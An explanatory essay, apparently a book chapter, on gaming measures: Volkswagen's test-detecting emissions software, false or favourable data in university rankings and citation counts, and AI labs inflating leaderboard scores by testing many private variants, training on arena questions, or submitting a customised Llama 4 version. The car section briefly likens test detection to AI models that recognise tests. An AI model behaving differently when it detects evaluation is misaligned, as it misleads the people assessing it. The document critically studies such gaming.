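Diesel engines produce more soot and nitrogen oxides than petrol engines, and reducing one pollutant can increase the other. Feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine cuts nitrogen oxides but creates more soot. A filter catches the soot, but it gradually clogs. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, cited by Contag and colleagues, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but the company was required to make it last 120,000.

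A second method stores nitrogen oxides in a catalyst. The catalyst fills up within minutes, and the engine has to burn a richer mixture for a few seconds to clear it, which uses more fuel and produces more soot. A third method injects a urea solution into the exhaust. It is more effective, but the car has to carry the solution and somebody has to refill the tank. Engineers at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, programmed Audi's larger engines to inject less of the solution on the road, so the cars could have a smaller tank, more luggage space and longer intervals between services.

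Volkswagen admitted in its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the Department of Justice, signed in January 2017, that managers realised around 2006 that they could not design a diesel that would both meet the new American emissions limit and attract enough buyers. Their cars could meet the limit during a test, but not over years of driving without becoming too expensive or inconvenient for customers.

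In 2012 parts began to break in customers' cars. The engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much strain on the exhaust system. They improved the test detection rather than build a stronger system. Cars now started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software recognised a test. The software also checked whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody steers on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed the new software in existing cars when they came in for maintenance, and told customers it was an improvement.

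### Inside the software

Contag and colleagues worked out how the software detected a test by studying copies of the engine software and technical documents that circulate among people who modify their cars. They then wrote a program to search for the same function in other versions. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 software images, spanning eight years and more than a dozen models. That is 44% of the images, but the share of cars with a defeat device may be different, because the images were versions of software and not a sample of cars on the road.

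They also found that the Fiat 500X used a different device, which relied on a timer. Official tests have a known length, so a car that runs cleanly for that long will pass.

The German company Bosch supplied the engine computers in both companies' cars. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch had written the code for both devices, and no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the computers' code. The carmakers set its parameters for each model. The plea agreement, however, attributes the design to Volkswagen's employees and an engineering firm that Volkswagen half owned. The two accounts are compatible if Volkswagen decided what the software should do and Bosch programmed it, but neither document establishes how much Bosch knew about the software's use.

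### Three cars in California

The discovery began with a research contract from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, to measure how much European diesels sold in the United States polluted on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. One of them, Thiruvengadam (2019), says luck played a major role in what followed.

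Thompson, Carder and colleagues tested three cars for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). They fitted each with portable instruments and drove it on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. Two of the cars also went through the standard test at the California regulator's laboratory. The limit was about 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

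| Car | Laboratory result (grams per km) | Road result (multiples of the limit) |
|---|---|---|
| A, with a storage catalyst | 0.022 | 15 to 35 |
| B, with urea injection | 0.016 | 5 to 20 |
| C, with urea injection | – | At or below 1, but about 10 on the mountain road |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The report did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified cars A and B as Volkswagens.

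The researchers had ruled out some innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. The laboratory test included a cold start, when engines usually pollute more, while the road tests began with a warm engine, so this difference should have made the road results look better. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but it stayed under the limit at a constant speed on flat motorway.

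On the road, all three cars were generally well below the limits for carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons. The excess emissions were of nitrogen oxides, the pollutant that was expensive to control.

Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested. Their measurements showed that something was badly wrong with two of them, but not whether the cause was a fault, poor design or fraud.

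### Seventeen months of explanations

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. A group of engineers formed to answer the regulators' questions, and senior managers decided to hide the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. Over the following year, the company blamed driving patterns and technical problems and offered repairs that did not address the real cause.

California's regulator, working with the EPA, asked increasingly specific questions and ran its own tests. Its greatest leverage was the regulators' threat to withhold the certificates Volkswagen needed for its 2016 models. On 18 August 2015 Volkswagen managers approved a script for the next meeting that continued to conceal the defeat device. The following day an employee ignored his instructions and told the regulator that some cars treated emissions differently on a dynamometer than on the road. Volkswagen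 formally admitted to the device on 3 September, and the EPA made the matter public on 18 September.

Volkswagen took longer to admit that its larger engines were also affected. In March 2015 Audi employees had told California's regulator that these engines did not have the same problem, and received approval for the 2016 models about a day later. On 2 November Volkswagen still denied that the engines contained any forbidden software. Later that month Audi conceded that they had a defeat device too.

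### Who knew

The plea agreement says that six senior employees, whom it calls Supervisors A to F, knew that the cars failed the American standards and that software hid this. One of them was in charge of developing Volkswagen-brand cars and had about 10,000 people under him.

Several employees objected. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues that a function borrowed from Audi was pure cycle-beating and that they could not use it in its existing form. That autumn others took their concerns to the head of engine development, who told them at a November meeting to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 two managers told engineers to destroy a document that explained how the software worked. Engineers raised their concerns again before adding the steering wheel check, which a more senior manager approved in 2013.

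All six ranked below the company's management board. The agreement does not say that board members knew, but it does not clear them either, because it states that it omits some of what prosecutors and the company had learned. About 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi had deleted thousands of documents as the company prepared to confess, so some evidence had to be recovered.

The software was in about 585,000 cars in the United States. Volkswagen said in September 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide were affected. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Settlements with American customers and payments to reduce pollution cost about $11 billion more. The total is roughly $26,000 for each affected car in the United States. In May 2025 a court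 in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud, sentencing two to prison and giving the others suspended sentences.

Contag and colleagues say regulators depend on heavy fines because a laboratory test is so unlikely to reveal this kind of software. But heavy fines may also encourage a company that has started cheating to conceal it. In April 2014, staff briefed one of the six managers on the possible fines if regulators found the device, and the concealment continued for another 16 months.

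### Tuning a car to the test

Other carmakers' cars also polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to an article from the University of Michigan.

A car can produce such a gap without recognising the test. Suppose its software weakens the emission controls whenever the air is colder than 15°C, and laboratories run the test at over 20°C. The car will pass, then pollute heavily all winter. The manufacturer can say that weakening the controls protects the engine from damage, which the rules allow as a reason. This is closer to effort shifting than to test detection, because the engineers concentrate on the conditions in which laboratories test the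 car.

ICCT (2016) found that the exemptions in American and European law were effectively identical, but the rules on disclosure and penalties differed. Before a car went on sale, American rules required its manufacturer to list and justify every device that altered the emission controls. Volkswagen therefore had to lie to American regulators, whereas many manufacturers in Europe openly claimed an exemption.

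Courts disagree about how much of this tuning is legal. In 2020 an English judge ruled that Volkswagen's own software was a defeat device under European rules and called the answer "so plain" (AOL, 2020). Claims by about 1.6 million people against a range of manufacturers have been much harder to decide. The High Court rejected most of the main allegations in July 2026, after a trial that examined 20 sample vehicles made by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan (*Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation*, 2026).

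The judge held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and must be intended to make the emissions controls work better when it does. Weaker controls on the road are not enough. Only three of the 20 vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroëns, were found to have a defeat device, according to Solicitors Journal's *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling* (2026). The claimants' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), acknowledge that the judge was not persuaded that the Mercedes device had changed the car's emissions in practice.

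Both sides agreed that the law did not require these vehicles, built between 2012 and 2017, to meet the test's limits outside the test. The contractors in Texarkana similarly argued that they had promised a higher test score and delivered it. In the carmakers' case, the written rules supported this argument.

The claimants' lawyers say the judge's definition is too narrow and departs from decisions of the European Union's highest court. She found that a wider definition would cover more devices, including some in cars from every lead manufacturer, but that most of the allegations would still fail. Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports that she refused permission to appeal on 8 October 2026, so the claimants would have to ask the Court of Appeal for it. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*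 reports that Mercedes has told a London court it owes its customers nothing because they lost nothing.

### Taking the test onto the road

The European Union's main remedy was to add a road test with portable instruments like those used in California. A European Commission working group was already preparing one before the scandal, as ICCT (2014) noted. The test became binding for new models in September 2017. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and the EU later reduced this to 1.43 times. Both limits are much lower than the earlier average of more than six times, but they apply to an official test drive, and a car may still pollute more in everyday use.

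A road test deals with both kinds of gaming. Traffic, weather and hills vary, so software cannot easily match the journey to a known pattern, and a manufacturer has to make the emissions controls work over a wider range of conditions. But the official road test has limits, such as a range of permitted temperatures, and a manufacturer can tune a car to those. The West Virginia measurements were so revealing partly because Volkswagen had not prepared the cars for those routes. Regulators can keep some of that advantage by testing cars already in use, without warning and on unpublished routes, much as Bevan and Hood recommended for hospital inspections. Evaluators of AI models that recognise tests face a similar problem.

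Road tests are better at detecting excess pollution than at identifying its cause. In the English case, the judge found that none of the methods for isolating the effect of one software setting was entirely satisfactory. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step procedure for detecting suspicious settings by testing the vehicle, without access to its code. Contag and colleagues would like regulators to be able to examine the software, but they warn that this is difficult even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Their program could recognise Volkswagen's device in hundreds of versions because they already knew what it looked like.

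## University rankings

Publishers of university rankings combine several measures into one score and list universities in order, so that applicants can see which are better. A university can rise in the list only by overtaking another, whereas every carmaker can meet an emissions limit at the same time. U.S. News & World Report, a former news magazine, has ranked American universities since the 1980s and law schools since 1990. For most of that time it relied heavily on figures that the universities supplied.

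### How a league table is computed

U.S. News ranks law schools on ten measures. Blueprint Prep's *2026 U.S. News Law School Rankings Recap* lists the weights, and Above the Law's *End of an Era* (2026) shows that U.S. News kept them for its April 2026 ranking.

| Measure | Weight | Improvement worth as much as one extra point of employment (in standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Employment ten months after graduation | 33% | 0.10 |
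| Passing the bar exam at the first attempt | 18% | 0.18 |
| Opinion of other law schools | 12.5% | 0.26 |
| Opinion of lawyers and judges | 12.5% | 0.26 |
| Passing the bar exam eventually | 7% | 0.47 |
| Students per teacher | 5% | 0.66 |
| Admission test scores | 5% | 0.66 |
| Undergraduate grades | 4% | 0.83 |
| Students per librarian | 2% | 1.65 |
| Share of applicants admitted | 1% | 3.30 |

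The measures come in different units, so U.S. News converts each one into standard deviations from the average, as Spivey Consulting's *How does U.S. News actually rank law schools?* explains. If a school scores *x* on a measure with weight *w*, and all schools together have an average of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, the school's total is

*S* = Σ *w*(*x* − *m*)/*s*,

where the sum runs over the ten measures. U.S. News then expresses each total as a percentage of the highest one and rounds it to a whole number.

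TaxProf Blog (2026) lists 194 law schools with the share of their graduates in jobs that earn full credit, averaged over two graduating classes. The average share is 86.9%, and the standard deviation is 10.0 percentage points. One extra percentage point is therefore a tenth of a standard deviation and adds about 0.33 × 0.1 = 0.033 to a school's total. This is approximate because the real formula also gives partial credit for part-time and short-term jobs.

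Suppose a school has 200 graduates a year, and the number who find such jobs rises from 180 to 184 and stays there for a second year. Its employment rate rises from 90% to 92%, and its total score rises by 0.066. If schools were ranked on employment alone, it would climb about 20 places, because many schools have rates close to 90%. To estimate the effect on the overall ranking, assume that total scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. A school in the middle would then gain about six places, while one two standard deviations above average would gain less than one, because few schools have scores close to its own.

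Small differences can still decide the top places. In April 2026 Stanford became the first law school to push Yale out of first place in the U.S. News ranking. Among the most recent graduates counted, 98.4% of Stanford's 199 and 96.2% of Yale's 215 had outcomes that earned full credit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026). Five more Yale graduates with such outcomes would have closed that gap. Stanford also benefited because U.S. News gives extra credit for passing bar exams with higher failure rates, such as California's.

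A measure with a low weight can matter a great deal if a school is far enough from the average. Yale's ratio of librarians to students was once almost six standard deviations above average. At a weight of 2%, that added nearly 0.12 to its total score, the same gain as a rise of 3.6 percentage points in its employment rate. Spivey Consulting estimates that Yale would not have tied for first place that year without its librarians.

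### What law schools changed

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how these rankings affected law schools. Their 2016 book, *Engines of Anxiety*, draws on more than 200 anonymous interviews with deans, admissions officers and others, according to GSRA. The rankings formula then gave more weight to reputation and test scores, and less to employment, than it does now.

Law schools moved money to whatever the ranking formula counted. They offered more scholarships to applicants with high scores on the LSAT, the admission test, which left less money for applicants who needed it. They also sent glossy brochures to the academics who filled in the reputation survey.

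Admissions officers paid close attention to the median LSAT score of the entering class because U.S. News used it. If 101 students in a class of 200 score at least 165, the median is at least 165 whatever the other 99 score. An applicant with 165 therefore helps a school reach that median, while one with 164 helps no more than one with 150. Some schools moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, or suggested that they start elsewhere and transfer in the second year, because neither group counted towards the median. U.S. News closed the first loophole around 2009 by including part-time students.

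Law schools' employment figures were even easier to improve. For years graduates with any job counted as employed, including those working in a bar or a shop. Some schools also gave their unemployed graduates temporary work that covered the date of the count. The American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools, later required them to report 45 types of job separately, and U.S. News now gives less credit for jobs that are part-time, short-term or unrelated to law.

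Only some of these changes were gaming. If a school hires a good careers adviser and more of its graduates become lawyers, the measure and the goal improve together, even if the dean was thinking only of the ranking. Paying a graduate to shelve books for the week of the count improves only the measure. Scholarships for high scorers are harder to classify. The school gets stronger students, but most of them would have gone to another law school, so legal education as a whole gains little, while poorer students pay more.

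Many staff were sincere about these changes. Some had come to believe that a higher median meant a better school, an example of what researchers studying companies call surrogation. A dean who believes this will reorganise the admissions office without feeling she is cheating. Interviews are a good way to discover such attitudes, and anonymity probably made people franker about their tactics. But interviews cannot show how many schools used each tactic or how much it changed their ranking.

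### Columbia's numbers

Columbia University rose in the U.S. News ranking of national universities from 18th place in 1988 to second in the ranking for 2022. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, investigated why in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022). He compared the university's figures with other data, most of which Columbia had published or filed with the government.

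| Item | Weight in the ranking | Columbia's figure | Figure from other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with fewer than 20 students | 8%, for all class sizes together | 82.5% | 62.7 to 66.9% |
| Classes with 50 or more students | (included above) | 8.9% | 10.6 to 12.4% |
| Full-time teachers with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | At most 96% |
| Teachers who work full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |
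| Students per teacher | 1% | 6 | 8 to 11 |
| Spending on instruction | 10%, with other spending | $3.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Students who graduate within six years | 22.6%, for three such rates | 96% | 92%, including transfer students |

Thaddeus checked class sizes by listing classes and their enrolments from the university's online directory. The ranking counts only classes with at least one undergraduate, and the directory did not show which graduate classes had any. He therefore calculated the share of small classes twice, first assuming that none of the advanced classes open to undergraduates had any enrolled, and then assuming that all of them did. Columbia's reported figure was far above both results.

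The figure for spending on instruction depended on how Columbia classified its costs. Columbia told the government it had spent $3.1 billion on instruction, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Its financial statements, which had the same total, listed about $1 billion less for instruction and $1.2 billion for patient care, a category missing from its report to the government. Some overlap is reasonable, because medical students learn by watching doctors treat patients. But Columbia's doctors handled more than 3,500 patient visits a year for every medical student, and students can hardly have been present at most of them.

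Columbia's graduation rate was accurate under the ranking's rules, which left out students who transferred from other colleges. Transfers made up more than 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates, and only 85% of those transfers graduated within six years. Including them would lower the overall rate by four percentage points and move Columbia from sixth to 26th place on that measure. This is selection, but it resulted from the ranking's rules, and nothing shows that Columbia admitted so many transfers to benefit from them. Other universities also used favourable definitions. Thaddeus found that all of the top ten appeared to leave graduate students out when they counted students per teacher, contrary to the guidelines.

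Columbia announced in June 2022 that it would not submit data that year. In September its provost, Mary Boyce, acknowledged that it had relied on "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class sizes and teachers' degrees, according to I Love the Upper West Side's *Following Controversy, Columbia Drops to No. 18 on U.S. News List*. By the university's new count, about 57% of its classes in autumn 2021 had fewer than 20 students, an even lower share than Thaddeus had estimated. Neither the admission nor his analysis establishes that anyone deliberately misreported the figures. In 2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by students over the data.

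U.S. News removed Columbia from the ranking for a time and then placed it 18th, according to The Harvard Crimson. The fall does not measure how much the wrong figures had helped, because Columbia had sent no data for the new edition and U.S. News had to use other sources. Fortune's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions over sky-high value* (2022) reports that Thaddeus told a reporter it would be ridiculous to conclude from the new rank that Columbia was worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley.

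### A dean goes to prison

There was much less doubt about intent at Temple University in Philadelphia. By 2014 Moshe Porat, dean of its business school from 1996 to 2018, and two colleagues were sending U.S. News false data about the school's MBA programmes. The false data included students' work experience and how many had taken the GMAT, the usual admission test for business schools.

The part-time programme rose from 53rd place in 2014 to 20th, 16th and then seventh in 2017, according to the Justice Department's *Former Temple Business School Dean Convicted of Fraud*. The online programme ranked first in the country four years in a row. Porat advertised these results and told students their degree was like a share rising in value. Over three years, the two programmes' combined enrolment grew from 221 to 530, and the extra students paid almost $40 million in tuition, according to the Justice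 Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*.

The scheme collapsed in January 2018, when an article said that every student in the programmes had taken the GMAT. Other administrators knew this was false and told U.S. News. The school had reported test scores for all 255 new students in the online programme, though only 50 had submitted any. When U.S. News resumed ranking the two programmes, both came 41st, and enrolment fell sharply.

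A jury convicted Porat of fraud in November 2021. A judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison*. He appealed on the grounds that the students had received the education they paid for. The appeal court replied that the students had also paid for a degree from a highly ranked school, and that the jury was entitled to think they did not get one. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court won’t review the fraud conviction of former dean* (2025). Porat still says he is innocent and blames a subordinate.

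His lawyers called the rankings arbitrary and unscientific in their petition to the Supreme Court, and many critics would agree. But several students testified that they had chosen Temple because of its rank, so a measure can be worth money to the people it describes even if it reflects little about the teaching.

### Counting citations

Global league tables rely more on research, and many count citations, which are references from one paper to another. A paper that many others cite has usually influenced its field, but researchers choose whom to cite and can cite themselves.

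A 2010 reform gave Italian academics a strong reason to raise their citation counts. Scientists who wanted promotion first had to qualify nationally, which usually meant exceeding thresholds for publications and citations. In *Citation Gaming Induced by Bibliometric Evaluation* (2019), Alberto Baccini, Giuseppe De Nicolao and Eugenio Petrovich calculated what share of the citations to each country's papers came from papers with an author in the same country, including authors citing themselves. Between 2008 and 2016 the share rose by about eight percentage points in Italy, roughly twice the average rise in the other large research countries they examined.

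The share can also rise without gaming, for example when researchers work more with foreign colleagues, because joint papers count as domestic for both countries. Baccini and his colleagues thought this an unlikely explanation, because Italian researchers collaborated abroad less than those in comparable countries. National totals cannot show who changed their behaviour. Giovanni Abramo, Ciriaco Andrea D'Angelo and Leonardo Grilli (2021) followed more than 15,000 Italian professors and took account of how much each had published and with whom. Self-citation rates rose by 9.5% on average after the new rules, so the effect seems real but moderate.

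Universities can raise their citation scores by paying highly cited researchers to name them as an affiliation. The Shanghai ranking, one of the best-known global tables, bases a fifth of a university's score on how many of its staff are on a list of almost 7,000 highly cited researchers published by the data company Clarivate. In 2011 the journal *Science* reported that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia had offered more than 60 such researchers about $72,000 a year each for short visits and for naming it as a second affiliation. Three years later the biologist Lior Pachter noticed that U.S. News ranked the university seventh in the world for mathematics, three places above Cambridge.

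This is reclassification, since the researchers do the same work in the same laboratories under an extra address. The Shanghai ranking's publisher responded by counting only each researcher's main affiliation. Some researchers then named a Saudi university as their main affiliation. The University of Córdoba in Spain suspended one of its chemists, Rafael Luque, without pay for 13 years because he had listed foreign institutions while holding a full-time post at Córdoba. After the Spanish newspaper *El País* publicised such arrangements in 2023, the number of researchers with a main affiliation in Saudi Arabia fell by about 30% in that year's list.

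Clarivate also began to exclude more people for suspicious publication and citation patterns, removing about 550 candidates in 2022, over 1,000 in 2023 and over 2,000 in 2024. In 2023 it dropped mathematics from the list because mathematicians cite so little that a small group of authors can reach the top by citing each other. By then, China Medical University in Taiwan had the most highly cited mathematics papers of any institution, although it had no mathematics department, according to an analysis by Domingo Docampo that *Science* reported in 2024.

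### What applicants learn

A ranking summarizes information that applicants would struggle to collect and compare themselves. Derek Muller, a law professor who studies the law school rankings, told Bloomberg Government that the rankings place schools in broad tiers that match employment results fairly well, though a shift of a few places means little. At eight of the schools on TaxProf Blog's list, three of them in Puerto Rico, fewer than 70% of graduates had full-credit outcomes, which applicants should know before borrowing heavily to attend one of them.

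Thaddeus thinks applicants would do better to use government websites that compare colleges on particular points. A future engineer, for example, gains nothing from small literature classes that improve a university's average. However, applicants seem to respond more to ranks than to the data behind them. Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith (2013) found that a college received about 1% more applications for each place it rose in the U.S. News ranking. When U.S. News published the same kind of data but listed the colleges alphabetically, the data had no effect on applications.

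Rankings also put pressure on weak schools, because fewer people apply to a school with a bad rank. It is harder to show that this pressure makes the schools better. TaxProf Blog projects that Ohio Northern's employment rate will rise from 74.6% to 85.2% in the next ranking, which would move it from 175th to 130th on that measure. Each figure averages two graduating classes, and both include the class of 2024, so the rate for the class of 2025 must be about 21 percentage points higher than the rate for the class of 2023. A law school rarely improves that much in two years, so luck or a better job market probably explains part of the rise.

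### Leaving the table

Universities that object to a ranking can stop supplying data, but they are still ranked. When Reed College in Oregon withdrew in 1995, U.S. News gave it low scores for the missing items and placed it in the bottom quarter of its category. In later law school rankings, a missing figure usually counted as one standard deviation below average. This kept most schools supplying data as long as only a few weak ones refused.

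In November 2022 Yale and Harvard stopped sending data for the U.S. News law school ranking, and more than 60 schools joined them. One complaint was that the formula penalised schools that helped graduates into public service or gave aid to poor students. Assigning Yale and Harvard below-average figures would have made the ranking look absurd, so U.S. News dropped every measure that depended on the schools' cooperation, 19% of the total weight, and used data that the American Bar Association publishes. It also reduced the weight of reputation, test scores and grades. The weight of employment rose from 14% to 33%, and that of passing the bar exam first time rose from 3% to 18%.

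U.S. News also changed its ranking of whole universities. In 2023 it largely stopped using figures supplied by colleges (Kelchen, 2023, *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*). It dropped class size and teachers' degrees, the two items Columbia admitted getting wrong. Tulane University fell from 44th to 73rd that year, although there was no sign that its teaching had suddenly got worse. The opinions of other universities still make up 20% of the score, according to UCLA Alumni's *UCLA's no. 2 public school ranking*.

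By 2026, whether a school took part made little difference to the law school ranking. FindLaw reports that 157 of almost 200 schools responded when U.S. News asked them to confirm or correct their data, and the rest were ranked anyway. The American Bar Association's (ABA) data also come from the schools, but a school takes a greater risk by lying to the ABA, which accredits it, than by lying to U.S. News. In 2012 the ABA fined the University of Illinois law school $250,000 for reporting false test scores and grades.

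The new formula gives law schools more reason to use a different tactic, which is to fund jobs for their own graduates. U.S. News used to give a full-time legal job funded by the school about three quarters of the credit it gave other legal jobs. Since 2023 it has given full credit if the job lasts at least a year. A school with 200 graduates can now raise that year's employment rate by two points by funding four fellowships. The change addresses one of Yale's complaints, and a fellowship may be the best available start for a graduate who wants to work in a legal aid office. It could also be a way to hide unemployment for a year. The ABA could distinguish the two by asking schools how many of their fellows still had legal jobs a year after the funding ended.

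## AI laboratories and their leaderboards

AI laboratories compete for rank much as universities do. When a laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes the model's results on well-known tests, and customers and journalists compare them with rivals' results. The laboratory is being evaluated, although the model takes the test. The goal is a model that does useful work, and the measure is the model's score or rank.

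Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A preference leaderboard instead ranks models by how often people prefer their answers to those of other models, so it has no fixed tasks or answer key. During a test, software called a harness gives the model each task, lets it use tools such as a program for running code, limits its time or number of attempts, and collects its answers.

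### Ranking models by vote

Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023, became the best-known preference leaderboard. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. If two models have scores *A* and *B*, the chance that a voter prefers the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

A model that leads another by 100 points beats it 64% of the time, and one that leads by 20 points wins 53% of the time. A model can therefore rank several places above another that voters like almost as much.

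Visitors can ask anything they like, so a laboratory cannot simply learn the answers in advance. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which combined data on 2 million votes and 243 models, found that large laboratories had other advantages. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this interest. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models to relatively few visitors.

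### The best of 27 variants

Laboratories could test several variants of a model on the site under false names, then publish only the score of the one they released. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected sample comparisons and asked the unnamed models who had made them. The researchers attributed 27 variants to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, ten to Google, and none to academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because models do not always identify their maker reliably.

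This is selective reporting, and it raises the score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each of 27 variants has the same true score, and the measured scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will probably score about 20 points too high. An error of 10 points is realistic, since the formula gives roughly that after 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents. With more votes, the error shrinks, and so does the benefit of picking the highest score.

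| Variants tested | Expected excess with an error of 10 points | Expected excess with an error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which operates the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap was within the margins of error, about 20 points for each score. That is correct, but a laboratory that can discard the lower score benefits from this kind of error.

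LMArena itself estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the bottom-right entry in the table. It adds that the gain fades as new people vote. If the site pools old and new votes, a 20-point excess based on 1,200 votes falls to 10 points after 1,200 new votes and to 5 after 3,600. But by then the laboratory may already have announced its rank. LMArena promised that if a laboratory had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to be stricter, by limiting private variants and publishing every score.

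Singh and colleagues also simulated variants that differ in quality. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The two figures cannot come from the same simulation, because testing more variants cannot lower the expected top score. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers chose.

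When variants do differ in quality, much of the gain from choosing the top scorer is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error is still 10, the top scorer of 27 variants will score about 45 points above the average variant, with about 36 of those points coming from a better model and 9 from luck. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help laboratories find their best model. This argument is sound as long as the variant that wins the most votes is also the most useful one.

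The two sides also disagree about whether the site favoured large companies. LMArena says that any laboratory could submit as many variants as the site had room for, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. But it also promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, so the earlier policy was probably unclear.

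### Training on the voters' questions

A laboratory that runs its own model for the site receives every question that visitors put to that model, so it learns more about what they ask when the site shows its models more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%.

Last month's questions are useful for training because many visitors ask the same things. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To find out how much a laboratory could gain from training on the site's data, the researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the site. They tested each version on 500 difficult questions from the site's users, and another AI model judged the answers.

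| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins against a rival model on the site's questions | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gain was specific to the leaderboard. But MMLU is a weak audit measure here, because a model can get better at answering people's questions without knowing more facts. The experiment does show that the data are worth having, but LMArena objects that it cannot show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard, because it used a fixed set of questions and no human voters.

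The site also stops showing older models. Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost disappeared from the comparisons, though the site officially listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of questions in English fell from over 80% in 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025. If the site retires a model that is good at Russian before many Russian speakers arrive, the model's score won't reflect that skill. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of question, removing one model halfway through changed the order of all four.

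### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and one of the models, Maverick, took second place on Chatbot Arena. But voters had seen a different version from the one Meta let people download. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see what had won the votes. The experimental version gave long answers with a lot of formatting and emoticons. It came fifth instead of second in LMArena's ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, so style explains part of its success but probably not all of it. The fall to 32nd was also less severe than it sounds, because many models had nearly the same score.

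In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then tightened its rules. In Meta's defence, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that no rule specifically forbade customised versions and that the entry's name included "Experimental". Meta's announcement, which Willison also quotes, attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". Even if Meta broke no rule, this was gaming, because Meta used that score to advertise Maverick's value for money and developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

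Some people also accused Meta of training its models on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran its generative AI work, said this was "simply not true" and blamed the mixed results on early problems at the services running the models. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. This confirms that the team switched versions, but not that it trained them on test questions. LeCun had said that he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have known at first hand.

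The downloadable Maverick was respectable but not the second-best model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

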